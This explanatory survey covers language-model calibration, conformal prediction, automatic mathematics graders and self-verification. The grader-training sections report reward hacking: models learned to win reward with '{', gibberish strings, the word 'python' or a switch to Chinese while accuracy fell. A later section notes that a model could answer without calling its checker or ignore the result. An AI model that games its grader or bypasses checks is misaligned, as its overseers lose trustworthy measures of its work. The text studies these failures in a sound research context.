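The model's 90% confidence is accurate for the 500 answers in the last row, of which 450 are right and 50 are wrong. But the model gave all 500 the same confidence, so the number doesn't help identify the wrong ones.

Calibration alone doesn't make confidence informative either. The model in the table is right on 760 of its 1,000 answers. If it had stated 76% every time, it would still be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence would say nothing about which answers to prefer. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, therefore report three measures:

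- The expected calibration error sorts answers into bands of similar confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. If only 400 of the 500 answers in the last row were right, that row would have a gap of 10 points. The row holds half the answers, so the overall error would be 5 points.
- AUROC measures ranking. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. It is 72% for the model in the table and 50% for the model that always states 76%.
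- The Brier score is the average of (c − z)², where c is the stated confidence and z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better.

The Brier score rewards honest confidence. If an answer has a probability p of being right, the expected score is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = p(1 − p) + (c − p)²

The first term on the right doesn't depend on c, and the second is smallest when c = p.

### Language models' calibration on mathematics

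In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues at Apple tested whether agreement among samples is calibrated. They took 50 samples for each question, grouped equivalent answers, and used the share of samples in the largest group as the model's confidence. They ran more than 650 experiments on models with about 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Two of their four question sets were mathematical, one containing school word problems and the other mainly competition problems.

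Base models, which have learned only to predict text, were well calibrated when they answered immediately in a word or a sentence, even if they had fewer than a billion parameters. Nakkiran and colleagues suggest that this is because training tends to correct mismatches between confidence and accuracy. If a model gives its most common answer to some questions 70% of the time, but that answer is right only 60% of the time, making those answers less probable would improve its predictions of its training text. The correction is easy to learn only if the model can estimate, before it starts writing, how often it will reach each answer.

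A model that works through a problem step by step usually can't make this estimate, and calibration on mathematics was poor when the models wrote out their reasoning. Base models became underconfident. On the school problems, their most common answer was almost always right, but it often led by only a small margin. If 25 of 50 samples agree and the rest are scattered, the agreement is only 50%, although the answer is very probably right. Models further trained to follow instructions were often overconfident, including when they wrote out their reasoning on the competition problems.

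The confidence a model states in words can also be unreliable. Wang and colleagues asked three models for ten responses to each question in a mathematical training set, and fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 50%. One of the three, Qwen3-8B, was right 59.3% of the time on eight mathematical tests, with a calibration error of 34.4 percentage points.

They then compared ways of training this model. Rewarding only right answers barely changed its calibration. Subtracting the squared difference (c − z)² from the reward improved it much more. But reinforcement learning uses the responses the model writes, and the model almost never wrote a low confidence, so the team first trained it on examples with a wide range of confidence levels.

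The target for each example was the average of the model's success rate on the question and the result for that answer. If the model solved a question in 20 of 50 attempts, a right answer got a target of (0.4 + 1)/2 = 70%, and a wrong answer got (0.4 + 0)/2 = 20%. The table gives the average results on the eight tests, with accuracy and AUROC in percent and calibration error in points.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
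|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 59.3 | 34.4 | 71.9 |
| Reward for right answers | 64.2 | 31.5 | 73.2 |
| Reward for answers and confidence | 65.3 | 14.5 | 82.4 |
| Varied examples, then the same reward | 67.2 | 8.6 | 86.3 |

The last model's calibration error was still 18.2 points on eight sets of other questions, such as trivia and reading comprehension. Calibration, like accuracy, depends on which problems the test contains.

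Greater ability doesn't guarantee better calibration. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and Huang, 2026) tested 15 leading models on 200 multiple-choice questions, including high-precision mathematics, and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) tested models on filling gaps in proofs and found none of them well calibrated overall. At the highest confidence level, however, confidence and accuracy differed by only 0.8 points for GPT-5.2 and 5 points for Claude Opus 4.5, compared with 12 points for Gemini 3.1.

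For *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues had the language model ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 unsolved conjectures from geometric analysis in August 2026. They told it to choose only conjectures it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling, and to state a probability for each. They later excluded 13 because the conjecture was already settled or the question was faulty. The model worked on the problems until 1 September. Its solutions came with Lean proofs, some of which assume geometric facts that Lean's library doesn't yet contain.

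| Stated chance | Conjectures | Average stated chance | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 |

The model's stated chances imply about 54 solutions, but it found 9. Its Brier score of 0.351 was worse than the 0.25 it would have got by stating 50% every time. But its AUROC was 71%, so it usually gave higher chances to the conjectures it went on to solve. The model was forecasting whether it would find a solution, which is harder to predict than whether a finished answer is right. It also chose the problems itself and kept only those it rated at 50% or more, so the experiment can't show how it would rate problems it thought it was unlikely to solve.

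### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses a model's unreliable scores to produce a set of answers, rather than a single one, with a statistical guarantee. Vladimir Vovk and collaborators developed it over several decades. According to the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), it needs no assumptions about the model and only minimal ones about the data. *Conformal Language Modeling* (2023) applied it to generated text, with the aim of producing a set that contains at least one acceptable answer.

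Yu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Prediction under Partial Verification*, describe a version for ranked candidates:

1. Take n problems for which someone can check the answers, and have the model produce a ranked list of candidates for each.
2. For each problem, record the position of the first right candidate.
3. Choose a failure rate α that you can accept. Multiply n + 1 by 1 − α, round up to a whole number k, and find the kth smallest of the recorded positions. Call it q.
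4. For a new problem, return the first q candidates.

Suppose the first correct candidates for nine problems are in positions 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4 and 9. For a failure rate of 20%, k is 10 · 0.8 = 8. The eighth smallest position is 4, so the method returns four candidates for each new problem.

This set has at least an 80% chance of containing a right answer. If we sort all ten problems, including the new one, by the position of their first right candidate and break ties at random, the new problem is equally likely to end up in any of the ten places. It therefore has an 80% chance of being among the first eight, and if it is, its first right candidate is in position 4 or earlier.

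The argument requires the problems to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival is equally likely. Independent problems from the same generator meet this condition, but changing the generator breaks it. Lample and Charton's network for backward problems got 98.4% of them right with its first answer, so calibrating on such problems with an allowed failure rate of 5% would almost certainly give q = 1. On forward problems, the same network's first answer was right only 18.9% of the time, far short of the 95% guarantee.

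Even with exchangeable data, the 80% is an average over problems, so the set might nearly always contain a right answer for easy problems and usually lack one for hard problems. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) cites proofs that no method can guarantee the same coverage for each input without further assumptions about the data.

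### When a checker can inspect the set

Yu and colleagues tested the method on 500 competition problems. A small language model with 3 billion parameters wrote 256 candidate answers for each problem, and a second model ranked them. With 300 problems used for calibration, sets meant to contain a correct answer 80% of the time needed 17 candidates on average, and sets meant to do so 90% of the time needed 105. On new problems, the sets contained a correct answer 80.5% and 90.1% of the time, respectively.

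None of the 256 candidates was right for 6.4% of the problems, so even returning all of them would include a right answer only 93.6% of the time. *Beyond Surface Statistics* (2026) makes the general point that such guarantees are meaningful only above a minimum failure rate, which depends on the pool of candidates.

A set of 105 candidates, at least one of which is probably right, is of little use to a reader without a checker. With a checker, a program can test the candidates in order and stop at the first that passes. If the checker is sound, that answer is right, whatever the failure rate was. The 90% is then the chance that the search will succeed, and q determines how many candidates to try. If none passes, either this problem is one of the failures or the checker has missed a right answer.

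Calibration also requires checking candidates. Finding the first right one for each of the 300 problems took about 8,420 checks on average at the 80% level. Yu and colleagues reduced this to about 1,520 without changing the resulting sets. Their program checks the first candidate for every problem, then the second for those still unsolved, and so on, until the results determine q. At the 80% level, q depends only on the 241st smallest position, so the program can stop without finding a right answer to the hardest problems.

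### Three different probabilities

"This answer is right with 95% probability" can mean at least three things. Suppose a network claims that two polynomials are equal, and suppose their difference has degree at most 20.

The first is a probability over inputs. If 95% of the network's claims about problems from some generator are true, a claim about a random problem from that generator has a 95% chance of being true. Accuracy, verifiability, calibration and conformal coverage are all probabilities of this kind, and they can change when the problems change.

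Another kind of probability comes from a checker's random choices. If the two polynomials differ, the earlier test, which compares them at one random point from a set of a million integers, has a probability of at most 0.00002 of missing the difference. The polynomials are fixed and only the point is random, so this bound applies to the particular claim being checked.

That limit depends on the choices being random. A language model used as a checker may also give varying verdicts, but asking it again is not like picking a new random point. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) notes that a judge that accepts a wrong answer once tends to accept it again, and that other judges tend to accept it too.

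The third probability is a degree of belief about a fixed fact. Once a claim has passed the test, we can calculate this probability from the other two. Before the test, 5% of such claims are false. At most 0.002% of these false claims pass, so at most one claim in a million is both false and accepted. The other 95% of claims are true, and all of them pass. The probability that an accepted claim is false is therefore at most 0.000001/0.95, or about one in 950,000.

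This calculation treats the claim as a typical one from the generator. If we know it comes from an unusually hard type of problem, we need a different starting figure, but the limit of 0.00002 stays the same.

### Can a mathematical fact have a probability?

Whether the two polynomials are equal doesn't depend on chance, but a probability between 0 and 1 can still express our uncertainty about it. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) compares two kinds of uncertainty about a computer's output. We may not know the program's input, perhaps because it depends on a coin toss that we didn't see. Or we may know both the program and its input but not have had time to work out the result. In the second case, thinking longer can settle the question without any new observation.

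Standard probability theory handles only the first kind. Under its rules, if A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. Let B be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is 7. If B is true, every statement implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2. Anyone who follows the rule must be as sure of B as of 1 + 1 = 2, even if they haven't computed the digit. The theory thus requires people to know every logical consequence of what they know.

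The usual defence of these rules is that anyone who breaks them can be led to accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. But a bookmaker who has computed the digit can win money from anyone who hasn't, and it seems wrong to call the loser irrational for that. The philosopher Ian Hacking addressed this problem in a 1967 paper on a more realistic theory of personal probability. According to Garrabrant and colleagues, he proposed weaker versions of both the rules and the betting argument. On such a view, a person needs to respect an implication only after learning of it. Garrabrant and colleagues object that this doesn't explain what probability to assign before then.

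"Logical Induction" instead limits the bookmaker. It describes a market with a share for every mathematical statement. A share pays one dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, and its price is the reasoner's probability for the statement. A slow process proves theorems one after another, while traders look for mispriced shares. The reasoner is a "logical inductor" if no trader can earn unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount, using a strategy that a computer can work out reasonably fast (in polynomial time).

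Suppose the reasoner kept pricing claims of the form "the nth digit of π is 7" at 50 cents, for ever larger n. If about a tenth of them are true, a trader who sold one share of each would receive 50 cents and pay out an average of 10 cents per share, so the trader's profits would grow without limit. To prevent this, the price must approach 10 cents if there is no fast way to predict the digits. Each digit is fixed, but 10% is still the most reasonable belief for someone who can't compute it.

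Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer program can meet this condition, and that its beliefs become calibrated and logically consistent in the long run. They also call the program ultimately impractical. It uses its resources inefficiently, and the proofs give little idea of how long this takes. The theory shows that a degree of belief about a mathematical fact can make sense, but finding out whether a particular model's 90% is a good one still takes measurements like those above.

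### Where confidence helps

Confidence is useful for deciding which candidates to try first. In the experiment with open conjectures, the model solved 4 of the 17 to which it gave at least a 75% chance of success, and 5 of the other 70. A mathematician with limited time would do better to start with the 17, even though the stated chances were far too high.

The model's confidence can also help choose among sampled answers. *Believe Your Model* (2026) tested this with the model DeepSeek-R1-8B on problems from several competitions. On the hardest set, from the 2025 tournament HMMT, the most common answer was right 69.1% of the time, and the best method that also used confidence was right 85.0% of the time. On another set, BRUMO, the most common answer was right 93.1% of the time, and using confidence raised this only to 94.3%.

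A second use is deciding when to give no answer. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 point, a wrong one costs L points and no answer scores zero. If a calibrated model has a confidence of c, the expected score for answering is c − (1 − c)L, which is positive when

c > L/(1 + L)

The model should answer when its confidence is above 50% for L = 1, and above 80% for L = 4. At 80%, the model in the invented example would give only the 500 answers in the last row, and 10% of them would be wrong instead of 24%, but it would also withhold 310 right answers. An overconfident model would answer too often under the same rule.

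The model's confidence matters most when no checker exists or when the checker times out. For example, no program can confirm that a formal statement means what its author intended, but a calibrated confidence can help decide which statements an expert should read first.

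## Errors measured in automatic graders

Language models now answer more mathematics problems than people can read, so programs called graders mark the answers, usually by comparing each one with a stored reference. The result counts toward a benchmark score or, during training, becomes the model's reward. Several recent studies have measured how often these graders are wrong.

### Extract, normalise, compare

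Suppose the reference answer is 1/2 and a model ends its solution with "So the probability is 0.5." Math-Verify, a free grading library from Hugging Face, handles this in three steps, according to a copy of its instructions on Ecosyste.ms:

1. It extracts the answer, 0.5, from the text.
2. It normalises the answer and the reference by converting both to SymPy expressions.
3. It compares the two expressions.

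An automatic grader may extract the wrong number or misread the notation, and no program can always tell whether two expressions are equal. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) gives an example in which SymPy failed to match −4ni with −4in. The symbols were in a different order, and the imaginary unit i was coded differently.

*CWM* (2025), a report on a language model from Meta, describes a grader that combines Math-Verify with a second grader. The second grader builds a growing set of equivalent expressions for both the answer and the reference by changing the notation, simplifying with SymPy and computing decimal values. It accepts the answer if the two sets share an expression. The combined grader accepts an answer if either grader does, so it rejects a right answer only when both graders are wrong, but a mistake by one grader is enough for it to accept a wrong answer.

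Grading against a reference answer doesn't use the original problem, as substituting back does, so it depends on the reference being right. If an answer key gave (1/17)sin(83x) as the integral of 17cos(83x), the grader would accept that formula and reject the correct one. Differentiating the key's formula would expose the mistake. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a synthesis of 58 studies, mentions one in which 16.4% of a model's supposedly wrong answers were right, but had been marked wrong because the reference was incomplete or the comparison had failed.

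Comparing an answer with a complete reference reveals missing solutions, which substitution doesn't. But the comparison requires a known answer, so it can't check the solution to a new problem.

### Rewriting right answers

Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, audited four graders in September 2026 without needing anyone to judge the answers. The audit applied 43 kinds of change to 4,990 reference answers, 2,000 of which Xin had generated artificially. Some changes, such as adding a full stop or writing a fraction as a decimal, kept the meaning, so rejecting the changed answer is certainly a false negative. Other changes, such as adding 1 to a number, made the answer wrong, so accepting it is certainly a false positive.

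The audit produced 307,420 verdicts. The table shows the results for right answers, in percent:

| Grader | Accepted | Reached a verdict | Accepted when it reached a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text normaliser from DeepSeek-Math | 95.2 | 100.0 | 95.2 |
| Three-stage grader with SymPy | 87.3 | 87.3 | 100.0 |
| Math-Verify, default settings | 79.9 | 100.0 | 79.9 |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions only | 53.8 | 100.0 | 53.8 |

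Each row covers only the kinds of answer that its grader supports, so the rows don't cover exactly the same set. But Xin also compared the two versions of Math-Verify on the same 31,266 pairs, and their verdicts differed on 49.9%.

Whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures with the default settings. For example, Math-Verify accepted \frac{1}{2}, one half in the typesetting language LaTeX, but rejected it with a full stop or a line break at the end. About half of the test answers had changes of this kind, which raises their share of the failures, but the grader also rejected 37.2% of these answers and only about 3% of the others. Hugging Face had earlier reported that a standard grader accepts only about 94% of its own reference answers, and attributed this to the difficulty of reading LaTeX. Xin's results suggest that much of the problem is easier to fix.

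These percentages don't measure how many right answers a grader rejects in practice, because models don't produce the 43 changes in the same proportions as the audit. They also depend on which answers are tested. Without the artificial answers, acceptance ranged from 57.5% to 88.3%, and the top two graders switched ranks.

A benchmark score depends on the grader as well as the model. Many mathematics benchmarks expect the final answer in a box, and acceptance of boxed answers ranged from 0% to 75.1%. According to Gupta and Joshi, the extraction method alone can change scores on the MATH benchmark by up to 10 points. Hugging Face reported in *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) that it had used Math-Verify to re-evaluate all 3,751 models ever submitted to its leaderboard.

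### Missing verdicts, and 10,001 for 10,000

The three-stage grader first looks for an exact match, then compares the answers as numbers, and finally uses SymPy. It never rejected a right answer. It failed only on answers it couldn't read, including every set and every unreduced fraction, such as 12/36 for 1/3.

Xin counts these cases separately from rejections. Otherwise, a grader that crashed on every wrong answer would appear to have a false positive rate of zero. The two problems also need different fixes. The three-stage grader needs to parse more formats, while Math-Verify mostly needs to ignore stray punctuation.

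A perfect record on right answers doesn't make a grader sound. The three-stage grader accepts 10,001 when the correct answer is 10,000, because it compares numbers with a relative tolerance of one in ten thousand. It accepts an answer p for a reference a if

|p − a| ≤ 0.0001 · |a|

The grader allows an answer to be off by 0.5 when the reference is 5,000, so a whole-number answer must be exact. It allows an error of 1 when the reference is 10,000 and 100 when it is a million. In the audit, it rejected every off-by-one answer when the reference was below 10,000 and accepted all 206 when it was 10,000 or more. The other three graders rejected all 206.

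Overall, the three-stage grader accepted 16.0% of the off-by-one answers, but that average depends only on how many large numbers the test contained. A grader can avoid this error by comparing whole numbers exactly.

### Rules and language models as graders

Real model answers cause similar problems. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three graders that follow hand-written rules on 1,000 problems from each of four mathematical training sets, and later on a set of general science questions. GPT-4o labelled each answer right or wrong, and its labels closely matched those of two people on a sample of 1,000.

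The table shows recall, the percentage of right answers that each grader accepted. The answers came from a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters.

| Grader | MATH | DeepscaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | General science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verl | 92 | 86 | 89 | 78 | 35 |
| Qwen-Math | 95 | 94 | 94 | 86 | 58 |
| Math-Verify | 95 | 94 | 95 | 88 | 47 |

When the graders accepted an answer, it was right at least 98% of the time. But they rejected some correct answers written in a different form from the reference, such as 45° for π/4, or n(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)/24 for "n choose 4". They also accepted a smaller share of the correct answers from stronger models, which solve harder problems with more complicated answers.

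*Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) tested graders on 250 problems chosen because their answers are hard to check. Three rule-based graders accepted 10.1%, 38.6% and 68.4% of the right answers, and none accepted more than 1.6% of the wrong ones. A neural network trained to score solutions accepted 91.7% of the right answers and 46.4% of the wrong ones at a low threshold. At a high threshold, these figures fell to 62.4% and 18.1%.

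A language model can also grade answers. It can convert π/4 to degrees without a special rule, but it can also accept nonsense. Gupta and Joshi report tests in which the "answer" was a single symbol or a stock phrase for opening a solution. On average, Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6% of these, GPT-4o 14.6% and o1 6.0%.

### How grading errors affect training

In reinforcement learning with an automatic grader, the model writes several answers to each problem, and the grader gives each a reward of 1 or 0. Training then makes answers with above-average rewards more probable and the others less probable. The model therefore learns to give wrong answers that the grader accepts (false positives) and to avoid right answers that the grader rejects (false negatives).

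On average, a right answer earns 1 minus the false negative rate, and a wrong answer earns the false positive rate. The difference between them is

J = 1 − false positive rate − false negative rate

Gupta and Joshi report error rates for two graders on MATH-500. A rule-based grader had no false positives and 10.4% false negatives, so J = 1 − 0 − 0.104 = 0.896. A language model grader had 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives, so J = 1 − 0.336 − 0.162 = 0.502. With the language model, right answers still scored higher on average than wrong ones, but the gap was much smaller than with the rule-based grader.

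Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this means for training. Let p be the probability that the model gives a wrong answer to a problem. In their simplified model, p changes over time at the rate

−η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²

Here η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything except J is positive when p lies between 0 and 1, so wrong answers die out if J is positive and take over if J is negative. If J is zero, nothing changes on average. When p is exactly 1, the rate is zero because the model never produces a right answer to reward. Rad and colleagues saw the same switch at J = 0 when they trained a small model to write Python programs with deliberately corrupted rewards.

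In this theory, errors slow learning without changing the final result as long as J is positive. One experiment in the synthesis came close to this prediction. Researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, which makes J equal to 0.2, and a model's accuracy on MATH-500 still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. But another model, Llama-3.1-8B, collapsed when the rewards for only 30% of the questions were reversed.

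Actual training stops after a limited time, so slower learning can lower the final score. The type of error also matters. At J = 0.3, the Python model scored 16.0% when most errors were false negatives and 14.6% when most were false positives, compared with 20.8% without errors.

The theory assumes that errors occur at random, but if a certain way of writing reliably triggers a false positive, the model can learn to write that way. Gupta and Joshi describe an arithmetic experiment in which the grader also rewarded wrong answers containing the word "python". The model's final accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% after normal training. Such a trigger may hardly affect J at first, because the model seldom uses the word before training reinforces it.

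Huang and colleagues found that a grader's ordinary errors, not just deliberately introduced ones, can weaken the model trained with it. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with Math-Verify as the only grader, and then with a language model rechecking the answers Math-Verify rejected. Rechecking raised the average score on six benchmarks from 55.0% to 57.3% and increased training time by about a quarter.

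Training the language model specifically for grading raised its recall from 49% to 62% on the answers that Math-Verify had rejected, and the answers it accepted were right more often. But after about 450 training steps with this grader, rewards rose sharply while accuracy did not. The model being trained was getting credit for answering with a single "{" or a long string of gibberish. That model's best average score was only 55.6%, so the grader that did better on a fixed set of answers was worse for training.

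A grader that gave only a verdict, without first writing out its reasoning, was much more robust. It accepted about 1% or less of several kinds of nonsense answer, and its rewards stayed close to GPT-4o's judgment throughout training. Huang and colleagues suggest that written reasoning gives a misleading answer more chance to influence the verdict.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports on training with incomplete software tests, which accept some faulty programs. The share of false positives did not increase in any of the three model families. On average, the tests still distinguished correct programs from faulty ones, so J was positive. But in one run, almost half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, which the average results didn't show.

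Models can also learn to avoid false negatives. Gupta and Joshi mention a model that switched to Chinese because its grader rejected answers in English.

### Checks that can only refute

Some checks never reject a correct answer but accept many wrong ones. For example, the comparison of definite integrals described earlier accepts the wrong answer (1/17)sin(83x).

Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, found that such a pass can be weak evidence that an answer is correct. They tested answers by Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters. The check for programming problems was a few public example tests. For logic puzzles, it covered the format and some of the constraints, and for olympiad problems, a language model looked for mistakes. The figures are percentages.

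| Benchmark | Check | Wrong answers rejected | Accepted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | Public tests | 91.3 | 20.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | Public tests | 89.2 | 24.0 |
| TACO | Public tests | 87.9 | 64.5 |
| ZebraLogic | Constraints | 34.8 | 73.0 |
| OlympiadBench | Language model | 12.5 | 46.3 |

The first four checks test necessary conditions, so every answer they reject is wrong. The language model can reject correct answers, but 95.8% of the answers it rejected were wrong.

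In November 2026, Xu and colleagues proposed learning only from the rejections. Their method, NOPO, samples 16 answers to each problem and makes the rejected ones less probable. It gives the accepted ones no direct reward. If c of the 16 answers pass, the push against each rejected answer is proportional to

(c/16) · 2/(1 + (q/p)^β)

Here p is the answer's current probability, q is its probability under a fixed reference model, and β is a positive setting. The second factor equals 1 when p = q. With β = 1, it falls to 0.18 when p is a tenth of q, so the method pushes much less against answers that have already become rare.

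The first factor is zero if no answer passes. Making 16 wrong answers less probable doesn't indicate which other answer should become more probable, so the model might make different mistakes. When some answers pass, at least part of the probability can shift to more promising answers.

The table shows the percentage of CodeContests problems for which at least one attempt was truly right.

| Training | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 512 attempts |
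|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 25.0 | 41.2 | 51.1 |
| Rewards for passing | 37.2 | 43.8 | 48.5 |
| NOPO | 26.9 | 50.5 | 67.0 |

Rewarding every answer that passed the public tests gave by far the best first attempts. NOPO preserved more variety, which helped when the model had many attempts. But someone with only the public tests can't tell which of the 512 programs is right, so the extra solutions are most useful to someone with a better checker than was available during training.

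NOPO also depends on how many mistakes the check finds. With a larger model, NOPO had the best score for 16 attempts on four of the five benchmarks. The exception was OlympiadBench, where the language model rejected only 8.8% of the wrong answers.

### An agent that did worse with a checker

Adding a reliable checker doesn't guarantee better answers. In August 2026, Yin described an agent that used a language model to split a mathematics problem into parts, solve them and combine the results. A SymPy-based checker tested the work along the way. The checker had passed all 42 of its own tests, but the agent solved 16, 15 and 13 of 20 problems in three runs. The same language model alone solved all 20 every time.

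Yin traces the variation mainly to how the model split up the problems. If the model posed the wrong subproblem, the checker could correctly confirm an answer that didn't help with the original question. By contrast, Elimelech and colleagues' checker left the model's solution alone unless an equation failed, and it improved accuracy.

Yin's test couldn't have shown an improvement, because the plain model already had a perfect score. It shows that this particular system made results worse on easy problems, but it doesn't show what a checker would do on problems that the model often gets wrong.

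The checker caught some errors. In one problem, the model gave 16m + 12 for an expression that should have been 8m − 4, and corrected it after one round of feedback. In another, the final answer was the interval from −1 to 1 instead of 0 to 1. Checks of the individual steps missed this mistake, but a separate check of the final answer caught it.

A third problem had the solutions 0 and 2, but the model gave only 2. Substituting 2 into the equation confirmed that it was a solution but did not detect the missing 0. A stronger check, which solved the equation with SymPy and compared the complete sets of solutions, did detect it. This check works only for equations that SymPy can solve completely, and the user could have solved those with SymPy alone.

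Yin hypothesizes that such a checker helps by warning users about doubtful answers rather than by raising accuracy. The study didn't measure how often the checker raised false alarms, and a user who has to investigate many of them may be worse off than without the warnings.

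## What checked answers show about the model

A collection of accepted antiderivatives doesn't show how often a network integrates correctly, because a sound checker removes every mistake. A network that is right 99% of the time needs about 1,010 attempts to collect 1,000 accepted answers, and one that is right 1% of the time needs about 100,000, but both collections contain only correct answers.

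Three claims are easy to confuse here:

- This answer is right. One sound check supports this claim, whatever produced the answer.
- The system as a whole releases only right answers. This takes an argument about the system's design, showing that no answer can reach the user without passing a sound check.
- The model is right in general. If this means "on average", the evidence has to include the failed attempts, on problems drawn at random from some source. If it means "on every problem of some kind", it takes a proof about the model or a check of every such problem.

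Right answers to some problems don't settle the others. The 2019 network integrated 30cos(39x) correctly and then failed on 17cos(83x).

### A gate with an exact solver behind it

In their position paper, Kong and colleagues propose a gate that every answer must pass. If f is the network and S is an exact solver, the system's output for a problem x is

f(x) if f(x) passes the check, and S(x) otherwise

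One example is AKOrN, a neural network for Sudoku. It was trained on puzzles with 31 to 42 digits filled in, and it solves 89.5% of puzzles with only 17 to 34. A gate that checks each grid would release those answers and send the other 10.5% of puzzles to a solver, so every released grid would be right.

The system never releases a wrong grid, because every answer it releases has either been accepted by the checker or come from a sound solver. This proof doesn't depend on the network's accuracy. If we replaced the network with a program that filled in random digits, the system's answers would still be correct, but nearly every puzzle would go to the solver.

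The guarantee depends on the model being unable to bypass the checker. A language model that can call a checking program may answer without calling it, or may ignore the result. Kong and colleagues therefore want the check to run outside the model's control. The system also has to read the problem correctly. NeurASP, another system they discuss, uses a network to read the digits from images and a solver to fill in the grid. If the network reads a 3 as an 8, the solver may return a correct solution to a different puzzle.

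The network determines how fast the system is and how often it needs the solver. With a pass rate p, the gate is faster on average than the solver alone if

network time + checking time < p · solver time

This assumes that the failed problems take the solver a typical amount of time. If the network tends to fail on the problems that take the solver longest, the gate saves less time.

For Sudoku, solving every puzzle exactly would be more than 200 times faster than using the gate. Kong and colleagues put the network's time at about 10 milliseconds and the check at less than a microsecond, but an exact solver needs only about 42 microseconds for the hardest puzzles. The real gap is probably much larger, because AKOrN reached 89.5% only by running 4,096 times on each puzzle.

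Trying the network first saves time when conventional methods are slow. For the Lyapunov functions described earlier, the network and its checks took about 14 seconds per problem, while the sum-of-squares search took 935. Even a pass rate of 10% would save about 94 seconds of searching per problem, more than the 14 seconds spent on the network and its checks. But the search often fails too, so it can't serve as a complete fallback. Conventional software can't solve every integral either. Without a complete solver, a gate can still ensure that every answer it releases is right, but it must sometimes return no answer.

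Before using the solver, the system can also give the network the reason for the failure, such as a conflict between one cell and the rest of its row. Kong and colleagues cite results on planning routes with delivery times, where an ordinary network broke the constraints on 38.22% of problems. A newer method that repeatedly refines its routes reduced that rate to 0.03% within ten steps.

### Can a model check itself?

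A gate needs a checker separate from the model. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, argue that the model can't do this job because checking an answer is a form of reasoning, so a model that reasons unreliably will also check unreliably. Kong and colleagues call self-checking circular because the model checks its answer with the same habits that produced the mistake.

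Kambhampati and colleagues argue that the common claim that checking is easier than solving applies to algorithms, and that a language model doesn't run one. It produces each symbol in the same amount of time, however hard the question is, and they describe this process as approximate retrieval from its training data. They see no reason to expect useful criticism from a model unless its training included examples of corrections as well as right answers. They recommend using the model to propose candidates and an external program to check them. The checker then makes the system sound, and completeness depends on whether the model ever proposes a right answer.

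Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4 on three kinds of problem, including colouring the points of a network and combining four numbers to make 24. When GPT-4 criticized its own answers and tried again, results got worse on almost every task, largely because it rejected correct answers. With a sound external checker, results improved substantially. Most of the improvement remained even when the program gave no feedback and only repeated the question until an answer passed.

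GPT-4 is an old model, but later studies found related problems. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, compared 37 models on nine sets of problems. They measured how much a checker helps by its gain, the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. If a model is right 60% of the time and a checker accepts 90% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones, 82% of the accepted answers are right, a gain of 22 points. If the checker instead accepts 95% of the right answers and 90% of the wrong ones, only 61% of the accepted answers are right.

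The gains were smallest when models checked their own answers and largest when they checked answers from a different family of models. Models that solved problems better were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or from models in the same family. Lu and colleagues suggest that the small gains are partly harmless, because newer models already check their work while solving and a second check adds less. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the outputs from the Qwen3 family, compared with 1–2% for two older families.

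Shared blind spots seem to matter too. *Verification Mirage* (2026) looked only at wrong answers to questions about medical images and hid which model had written each one. All six models tested were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than those of other models.

*Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of the checker in mathematics. Small models with 4 to 12 billion parameters answered each problem four times, and a checker examined the answers when they disagreed. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with taking the most common answer.

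| Checker | GSM8K | MATH-500 | JEEBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | −3.3 | −2.3 | −2.2 |
| A separate model with 117 billion parameters | +5.0 | +5.9 | +3.5 |

Both rows used the same instructions, candidates and selection rule. In one problem, a customer pays $4 for each mowing after the first four. The small model quoted this condition word for word, then approved a solution that charged for every mowing.

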